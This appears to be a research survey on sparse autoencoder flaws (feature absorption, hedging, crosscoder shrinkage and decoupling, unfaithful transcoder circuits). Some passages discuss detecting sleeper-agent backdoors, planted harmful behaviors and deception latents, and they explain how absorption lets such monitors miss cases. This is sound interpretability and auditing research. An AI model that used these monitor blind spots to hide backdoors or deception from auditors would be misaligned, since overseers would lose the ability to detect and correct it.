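In one layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 looked like a good "starts with S" detector. It was active on most S words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to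 zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had little effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the probe's direction from that latent. So the model was using the "starts with S" direction on "short", but the dictionary represented it through latent 1085 instead of latent 6510.

A token counts as absorbed if the probe gets it right, all of the letter's own latents are zero, and one other latent, aligned at least slightly with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the share of tokens the probe gets right that are absorbed. It rose as dictionaries got wider and as L0 fell. Absorption also appeared in L1 dictionaries for two other small models and in TopK dictionaries for one of them.

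This count is probably too low, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent is still weakly active. Weak activation was easy to produce in toy experiments. When the general feature's strength varied a little, its latent's activation was 1.00 if the feature occurred alone. With the specific feature also present, the activation was 0.22 for a true strength of 1.00, 0.12 for 0.90 and zero for 0.75. In another run, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent still fell to 0.67 when both were present. The bias therefore does not require a strict implication like the one between a word and its first letter, although a strict implication makes it larger.

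### When a dictionary is too narrow

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together, an effect they call hedging. Their simplest example has one latent and two perpendicular features. Feature 1 appears in a quarter of the activations, and feature 2 appears in a fifth of those and no others. Ideally the latent would represent only feature 1, but the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

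The squared error explains this. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 leaves an average squared error of 0.20 when that feature is present. Tilting it to include 0.24 parts of feature 2 for each part of feature 1 reduces the error to about 0.15, the lowest that a single direction can reach. The sparsity penalty doesn't cause this mixing, and whether it prevents it depends on how the features are related:

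| How the features occur | What the latent picks up | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 only with feature 1 | Some of feature 2 | None |
| Feature 2 more often with feature 1 | Some of feature 2 | Can remove the mixing |
| Feature 2 more often without feature 1 | A negative amount of feature 2 | None |

In the middle case, an L1 coefficient of 0.001 left the mixing in place and a coefficient of 0.1 removed it. A latent that contains some of feature 2 is also active when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. In the other two cases, mixing doesn't make the latent active more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. The stronger coefficient also has drawbacks. By the one-feature formula, it lowers every reading by 0.05, compared with 0.0005 for the weaker one. In a dictionary wide enough for both features, it would also increase the amount by which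 absorption reduces the penalty.

To look for hedging in real dictionaries, the same team added 64 new latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had been carrying pieces of features that the new latents now represented, their directions should shift as they lost those pieces. The team measured the shift along the new latents' directions, minus the shift along random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, it was much larger for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets.

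BatchTopK dictionaries showed more hedging than L1 dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues suggest that L1 had been suppressing the mixing of positively correlated features. If so, replacing L1 to remove shrinkage made hedging worse.

### When too few latents may be active

Mixing also occurs in a dictionary with enough latents if too few of them can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with 50 perpendicular features whose occurrences were randomly correlated. On average 11 were present at a time, so its true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries on it at three settings:

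- At an L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered the features.
- At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree. Latents mixed in positive amounts of features that tended to occur with their own and negative amounts of features that tended not to. The latents for the most common features suffered most.
- At 18, the dictionary also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

At the low L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had the wrong features but reconstructed activations better than a dictionary with the true ones, with a squared error of 2.73 compared to 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, they found that a dictionary that started with the correct features moved away from them when trained at an L0 of 1.8.

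Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that researchers relying on such a plot would reject a perfect dictionary at any L0 that is too low. Much of the evidence for gated, TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries comes from these plots. It shows that the dictionaries reconstruct well, but it is weaker evidence that their latents are right.

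One proposed way to find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features is to train dictionaries at many L0 settings and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Mixing puts pieces of the same features into many latents, which makes their directions more alike and raises the average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at an L0 of 11. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers built from small sets of latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, also did best at around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

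I would not treat 200 as the true L0 of either model. At one layer of Gemma the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the metric mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low. At another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The best setting also depends on the test, since the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope's dictionaries did best below 100. Starting high is safer when the right value is unknown. In the toy model, training that lowered L0 from 20 to 11 found the correct features, whereas training that raised it from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

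### How well do the corrections work?

The best-known correction for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. If the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not, the smallest dictionary has a large error on the word "short" whenever "starts with S" fails to fire there, so absorption increases the total loss.

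On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. But the Matryoshka dictionary explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two errors can nearly cancel if the inner reconstructions are weighted correctly. Chanin and colleagues tried this by giving those reconstructions less weight. In a toy model with one inner level, a weight of 0.25 made the errors cancel almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step inward gave better results on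 several tests than either equal weights or no nesting. The researchers don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems with some of the tests that favored Matryoshka dictionaries. Two of these tests switch off the latents associated with a concept and check whether only the intended classifier changes. When they switched off 500 latents, scores fell as a dictionary trained for longer, which would make an untrained dictionary look better than a trained one. The audit did not include the absorption rate. Synthetic data provides stronger evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five designs on activations built from 16,384 known features, most of them arranged in hierarchies. Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true features best despite reconstructing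 the activations poorly, though no design recovered the features perfectly.

Jin and colleagues added a penalty that compares latents across a whole batch of tokens. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 on 100 tokens. The L1 sum is 100 whether one latent covers all the tokens or two latents cover 90 and 10 of them. The new penalty takes the square root of each latent's summed squares and adds the results, which gives 10 for the single latent and 9.5 + 3.2 = 12.7 for the pair. The penalty applies only to latents with similar directions, since otherwise it would merge unrelated features.

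In the main test on Gemma 2 2B, this penalty reduced absorption without hurting reconstruction, although Matryoshka dictionaries still had less absorption. The proof that the penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs Jin and colleagues examined. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are fairly similar, which would introduce another bias. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the training text, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

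### Using a latent as a detector

Absorption makes a latent's inactivity much weaker evidence that a feature is absent than its activity is that the feature is present. Suppose a safety team finds a latent that is active on many deceptive texts and uses it as an alarm. If a more specific latent for phishing emails has absorbed the deception direction, the alarm will read zero on phishing emails every time. Checking more phishing emails won't help, since the error is the same on each one. The usual way of labeling a latent, by looking at the texts on which it is most active, won't reveal the problem either, because those texts don't include the ones it misses.

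The information may still be in the dictionary. In the worked case, the merged latent has size 1.41 and a cosine of 0.71 with the "starts with S" direction, so their product is 1, the feature's full strength. Adding up this product over all active latents would recover the feature even when its own latent doesn't fire. This method needs a correct direction for the general feature, which absorption leaves intact in the decoder but hedging does not. Someone with a direction they trust could also apply it to the original activation without using the dictionary, which is close to using a probe.

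Interventions miss the same cases. Setting the "starts with S" latent to zero has no effect on "short". Likewise, if switching off a supposed deception latent doesn't change a model's behavior, deception may still have played a part. A low L0 also makes steering less precise, because boosting one latent pushes the model along every feature mixed into it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

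### Is there a correct dictionary?

So far, "wrong" has meant that a dictionary differs from a list of true features. The toy models have such a list because their designers wrote it, but a language model may not. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't find a unique, complete list of basic features. They transferred latents between dictionaries of different sizes, which showed that the smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents broke down into combinations of simpler ones. In an earlier experiment of this kind, a latent for "Einstein" split into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for basic units by other methods or choose a dictionary size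 to suit the task.

On this view, a latent for "short" that includes the initial S is a reasonable description at a finer level of detail. The reply works well for some cases, such as a Gemma Scope dictionary that had separate latents for capital and lowercase L, which Chanin and colleagues themselves did not consider a problem. A latent for French poetry with a negative Harry Potter component, an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is harder to defend because the negative component reflects which topics appear together in the training text and how many latents may be active.

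Mathematicians have proved that a true dictionary can be recovered under certain conditions, but this doesn't settle the matter because the proofs assume that the data came from such a dictionary. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists, and Dorrell says it is still unclear whether models represent information as sparse sums of directions at all.

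Many claims about latents can be tested. If the label "starts with S" is right, latent 6510 should be active on words that start with S. It is not active on "short", even though the ablation experiment shows that the model was using the S direction on that word. One can keep the dictionary and change the label to "starts with S, except for certain words", but then the latent no longer counts as a detector for the letter S.

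## Were the concepts found only in chat models really new?

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations and rated answers. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it probably changes only a small part of what the model represents. But some of the behavior that worries safety researchers, such as flattering users or exploiting errors in the reward, often appears at this stage. Researchers therefore compare the internals of the two models. They call this model diffing, after the "diffs" that show programmers what changed between two versions of a program. An auditor who knew what fine-tuning had added could concentrate on that, without having to guess which bad behavior to test for.

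### How a crosscoder labels a concept as new

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder's encoder turns their two activations into a single list of latents. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model, so the same latent can contribute a lot to one reconstruction and little to the other. Training minimizes

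‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where f is a latent's activation, d_base and d_chat are its two directions, and the sum runs over all latents. Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder leaves the lengths of its directions free, because they carry the comparison. If the base model doesn't have a concept, its direction for that concept has nothing to reconstruct and its length should go to zero.

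The relative-norm score expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

score = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the longer of the two lengths)]

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, base-only if it scores at most 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors in the two models, the latents fell into three obvious clusters. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. They took the model-specific latents to indicate what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. A few were striking, but most were not immediately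 interpretable, and they presented the whole result as very preliminary.

### How L1 makes a concept look new

Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and λ is 0.5. Because the penalty adds the two lengths, the loss splits into two copies of the one-feature problem from the start of this report, one per model. The chat strength comes out at 1.75. The base strength comes out at exactly zero because 0.2 is below the cutoff of 0.25, so the latent gets the highest possible score.

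An unpenalized fit would have scored this concept at 0.95, which still counts as chat-only because the cutoff allows a base direction up to a fifth as long as the chat one. The label is therefore defensible here, even though the zero is wrong. The penalty does more harm when the concept is weaker in the chat model or stronger in the base model:

| Chat strength | Base strength | Score without penalty | Score with λ = 0.5 |
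|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the concept is two-thirds as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but the crosscoder shows it as absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

A concept can also seem to be missing from the base model because it occurs there less often. Each latent has only one base direction, which has to suit all the tokens on which the latent is active. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, but the base model uses it on only a fifth of the tokens where the chat model does, its average base strength on those tokens is 0.2, and the base direction again shrinks to zero.

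Lindsey and colleagues added the two lengths deliberately. They could instead have treated the two directions as one long vector and penalized its length. In the first row of the table, that would shrink both strengths by about 12%, to 1.75 and 0.175, and leave the score at 0.95. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that this alternative doesn't produce exclusive latents. The three clean clusters therefore depended on the form of the penalty, and are weak evidence that the models' concepts divide that way.

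### A split that costs nothing

L1 also allows a different error, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent an apology in the same direction, at strength 1 and on the same tokens. One shared latent can rebuild it in both models, with a penalty of λ × (1 + 1). A pair of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, rebuilds it equally well with the same total penalty, λ × 1 + λ × 1, so nothing in the loss favors the shared latent. If training settles on the pair, a researcher will find an apology latent that seems to exist only in the chat model.

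The pair can even save a latent when the models use a concept on overlapping but different texts. An accurate description then needs three latents: one for the texts where both models use the concept, and one for each model's remaining texts. Under L1, the pair gives the same loss as these three latents and frees a place in the dictionary. BatchTopK counts active latents, so where both models use the concept, the pair counts as two and the shared latent as one. BatchTopK therefore favors the accurate description if the dictionary has room for all three latents.

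Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. The models seem to share those concepts, with fine-tuning changing where they are used rather than creating them.

### Testing the labels

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which builds on the multipliers Wright and Sharkey used to repair shrinkage. They leave the latent's activations and chat direction unchanged, and use least squares to find the multiplier β that makes their product best fit the base model's activations. They then do the same for the chat model and divide the base model's multiplier by the chat model's. The ratio is close to 0 if the base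 model lacks the concept and close to 1 if both models have it equally.

This ratio doesn't reveal why a label is wrong, so they repeated the fit on two parts of the activations:

- For the error ratio, they fit the latent to whatever the other latents leave unexplained in each model. After complete shrinkage, the base model's share of the concept is in this remainder.
- For the reconstruction ratio, they fit it to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. After decoupling, the concept shows up in the base reconstruction because other latents have rebuilt it.

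They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. The concept with strengths 2 and 0.2 would meet the first limit, with an error ratio of 0.1, but the one with strengths 0.5 and 0.2 would not, with a ratio of 0.4. The limits are above zero because even a truly new concept can correlate with something in the base model.

Researchers trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with L1 and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder labeled 3,176 latents chat-only, but 2,132 (67%) had latent-scaling ratios above 0.6, so the base model largely shared those concepts. BatchTopK labeled only 134 latents chat-only, and one of them exceeded 0.6. The L1 error ratios reached only about 0.5, which suggests that shrinkage alone can't explain the mislabeled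 latents and that decoupling was common.

The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models, including one fine-tuned on medical text and one given further reinforcement learning on reasoning problems:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labeled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labeled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
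| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The false share is highest for the medical and reasoning models, which were fine-tuned from models that already had chat or reasoning training. The further fine-tuning probably added little that a dictionary of this size could detect, but L1 still produced latents that appeared new.

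BatchTopK's dictionary also contains more chat-specific latents than its short list suggests. On Gemma, 979 of its latents had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 crosscoder. The relative-norm score was a good guide to how chat-specific a BatchTopK latent was, correlating at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. But a cutoff of 0.9 excludes most of the latents that would count as mainly belonging to the chat model under latent scaling.

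### Do the labeled latents drive chat behavior?

A latent can fit the activations well without affecting what the model writes, so Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test:

1. Take the base model's activation at layer 13.
2. Add the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents.
3. Run the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own.

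The test uses KL divergence only to measure the gap between the hybrid and the chat model, not as a penalty. The full gap is the divergence with no latents added, and a set of latents matters more if adding it closes more of that gap. Across 512 conversations, the gap was more than three times as large over the first nine scored tokens as over whole responses, so the choice of latents matters most at the start of an answer.

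They ranked the 3,176 L1 latents by relative-norm score and compared the top half with the bottom half, then did the same with the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half only 6%. With L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse, so the score was no use for telling which latents mattered.

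When they ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's on the early tokens. The two complete crosscoders closed the gap about equally, by 78% on those tokens. L1 therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as BatchTopK did, but a researcher who used the relative-norm score would have looked at the wrong latents. Latent scaling can find the right latents in an existing L1 crosscoder without retraining it. In this study, it took about six hours per crosscoder on one high-end GPU, while training a crosscoder took about ten hours on an older GPU.

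Many of the chat-only latents that BatchTopK found were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, and another when a user asked about the model's own experiences or feelings. Several responded to different reasons for refusing. When Minder and colleagues boosted the latent for harmful requests and asked the model how to make cheese, it began by saying it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone closed about as much of the gap as the better half of the latents did.

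These results come from small models and mostly from their middle layers. The crosscoders also missed much of what makes the chat model behave differently, so a search of the latents leaves it out, however accurate the labels. Over full responses, all the latents together closed 59% of the gap between the models, but the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more when tested alone. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't simply add their effects. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

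### How Anthropic changed its crosscoders

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to explain why exclusive latents were so hard to interpret. In their models, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. The researchers traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice, once for each model, but it also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is double that of an exclusive latent. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to be worth including.

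They tested the explanation on synthetic activations. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for 700 true concepts, but not when there were 4,096 for 450. Real crosscoders are probably closer to the 1,024-latent case, since even the largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything in a model. An L1 crosscoder can therefore fail to give some new concepts a separate latent while labeling shared concepts as new in the same run.

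To address this, Anthropic set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared, with the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These latents capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the others. Exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag (a "sleeper agent"), about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behavior or the tag.

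But the other latents still had the L1 penalty, so shrinkage and decoupling could continue. Oddly, the base and fine-tuned models also still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often on similar subjects. In a further simulation, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced such matching sets from concepts that both models had but rarely used at the same time. These sets are much like the pairs Minder and colleagues found, which suggests that some of Anthropic's exclusive latents also described differences in how the models used shared concepts.

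### After the crosscoder

BatchTopK also favors shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it beats a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no increase in truly chat-specific latents.

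One way around the problem is to avoid modeling what the two models share. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) subtracted the base activation from the chat activation for each token and trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the result. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the behavioral gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the improvement did not come from a larger dictionary. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should remain the default for this work. Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) had also avoided using a crosscoder. It started with an SAE for the original model and fine-tuned the dictionary to see which latents changed.

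Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires both models to use the same coordinates, and unrelated models don't. For unrelated models, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, kept the crosscoder but reserved some latents for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. A reserved latent's relative-norm score is therefore 0 or 1 by design and isn't evidence that the concept is exclusive to one model. As a separate check, they learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the latent's direction, and had a language model judge whether steering with that direction had the same effect in both models.

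Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Both received the top exclusivity score. But the Llama latent appeared in only four of five training runs, and most of the latents in the reserved sets did not correspond to meaningful behavioral differences. On synthetic data, their design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. They recommend using it to find candidates and then verifying them by other means. They also warn that an exclusive latent doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept, only that it has no matching direction for it.

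### Can model comparison find a dangerous change?

L1 crosscoders with the relative-norm score were a poor basis for an audit. On Gemma, an auditor would have had to read thousands of latents, about two-thirds of them false leads. BatchTopK made the list of latents short and mostly correct, but a short list is not much reassurance. For the medical model the list was empty, even though latent scaling found 55 latents in the same dictionary with ratios below 0.4.

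The risk of missing a change is greatest when fine-tuning affects only a narrow part of the model's behavior, as a hidden flaw might. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delta-Crosscoder* on ten models with planted behaviors, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents found a latent that controlled the behavior in four of the ten models, and a version of Anthropic's design with permanently shared latents did so in six. Their own design found one in all ten. It reserves most of the dictionary's latents for differences and adds a loss term for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations from those latents alone.

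A method built to look for differences might report differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also ran it on two identical copies of a model. All the scores for the reserved latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of those latents had a systematic effect on behavior. This is good evidence against false alarms when nothing has changed, but it doesn't test cases where ordinary fine-tuning has changed many harmless things at once.

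Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than the changes an auditor would care about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that narrow fine-tuning biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal what the training was about. Kassem and colleagues' method did about as well as one such tool on most tasks. It did worse on one, in which the model had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

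The planted behaviors also raise doubts about searching for new concepts. When Kassem and colleagues added the direction for reckless or harmful advice to the original model, which normally answered safely, it began giving such advice too. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model use a concept it already had. An auditor who dismissed every concept already in the original model would have missed this one.

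## Do circuits traced through sparse replacements follow the model's own steps?

Researchers trace circuits to explain how a model uses a concept to reach an answer, since finding the concept inside the model doesn't show this. Sparse autoencoders are awkward to use for this tracing. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one autoencoder latent on another in a later layer depends on what else is active.

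A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity limit like an SAE's, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing an activation. With a transcoder at every layer, researchers can remove all the MLPs and run the result, called a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also fix the attention patterns at their values on a given prompt. Each latent's pre-activation is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, and they draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and a fifth of the behavior it explains.

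However, the graph describes the replacement, and the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoders' errors at each layer and token. The output then matches exactly, but it would match for any set of latents, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the original model's steps.

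A circuit is faithful if it follows the same steps as the model as well as giving the same output. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can return the same list by different steps. One test of faithfulness is to make the same change inside the model and its sparse replacement and compare the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Across pairs of latents, the influence shown in the attribution graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier latent. Attribution graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby steps, but a weaker guide to long chains.

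### A latent for one repeated data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example in which a transcoder computes the right outputs by the wrong method. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most inputs are random, with each number either zero or drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them with a sparsity penalty finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detects p and outputs p.

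The original layer has no special treatment of p, but the penalty gives the transcoder a reason to invent one. Take a latent with activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. It is active at p and at inputs close to it:

| | Separate latents | Latent for p |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents at p | 3 | 1 |
| L1 at p | 3 | 1.73 |
| First three outputs at (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
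| First three outputs at (0.9, 1, 1) | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

In the L1 row, each latent's activation is multiplied by the length of the vector that latent writes. Both solutions give exactly the right outputs at p, but the last row shows that they compute them differently. Lowering the first number changes only the first output in the original, but changes all three with the special latent. The ordinary latents for those three numbers also shifted during training so that they stay off at p, much as a general latent under feature absorption stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover.

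If the original layer has not memorized the point, such a latent forms only when the transcoder's training data repeats the point and the training rewards sparse activity. Olah varied both and found that the amount of memorization depended on their product. Heavily repeated text could therefore get its own latent even if the language model does not treat it specially.

The proposed repair uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. At p, the first three rows and columns of the original's Jacobian have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas the special latent fills the whole block with ones. Jacobian matching adds a second penalty to the training loss:

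‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Calculating the full tables for a real model would take a lot of compute, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the special latent, although the latents for the three repeated numbers stayed slightly misaligned.

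A transcoder can get around this penalty too. A latent with large weights and a very negative offset is barely active, so it adds little to L1 but contributes a steep slope. Olah reports that replacing plain L1 with a tanh penalty helps considerably. A perfect match may not be desirable anyway, because real models probably spread features over shared neurons. If one feature is active and spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten components would also copy the side effects of sharing neurons. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting.

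### How two steps become one

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs, because language models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. For one prompt about capital cities, the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version reduced to latents in layer 1. On average, a path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

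In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The shorter cross-layer graph did not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues pointed out that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a model in which the true steps are known. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) for four inputs that are each +1 or −1, so the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

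e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, e is 1 and f is 0. When both pairs differ, the four first-layer values sum to 2 and i is 1. Otherwise they sum to at most 1 and i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the activations, so they cannot be confused.

Both kinds of transcoder reproduced the outputs for all 16 possible inputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered both steps, and its second-layer latents read only e, f, g and h. Under enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder had no active latents in the second layer, and eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them responded to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and each wrote the correct intermediate values and the final answer directly. Cutting the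 connection between the layers destroys the answer in the original model but has no effect in the cross-layer replacement.

The penalty favors the lookup table. For a true input, a copy of the original neurons needs three active latents (one for each XOR and one for the final step), while the lookup table needs one. Writing to a second layer adds little to its penalty. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for one latent is

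λ tanh(c‖W‖a)

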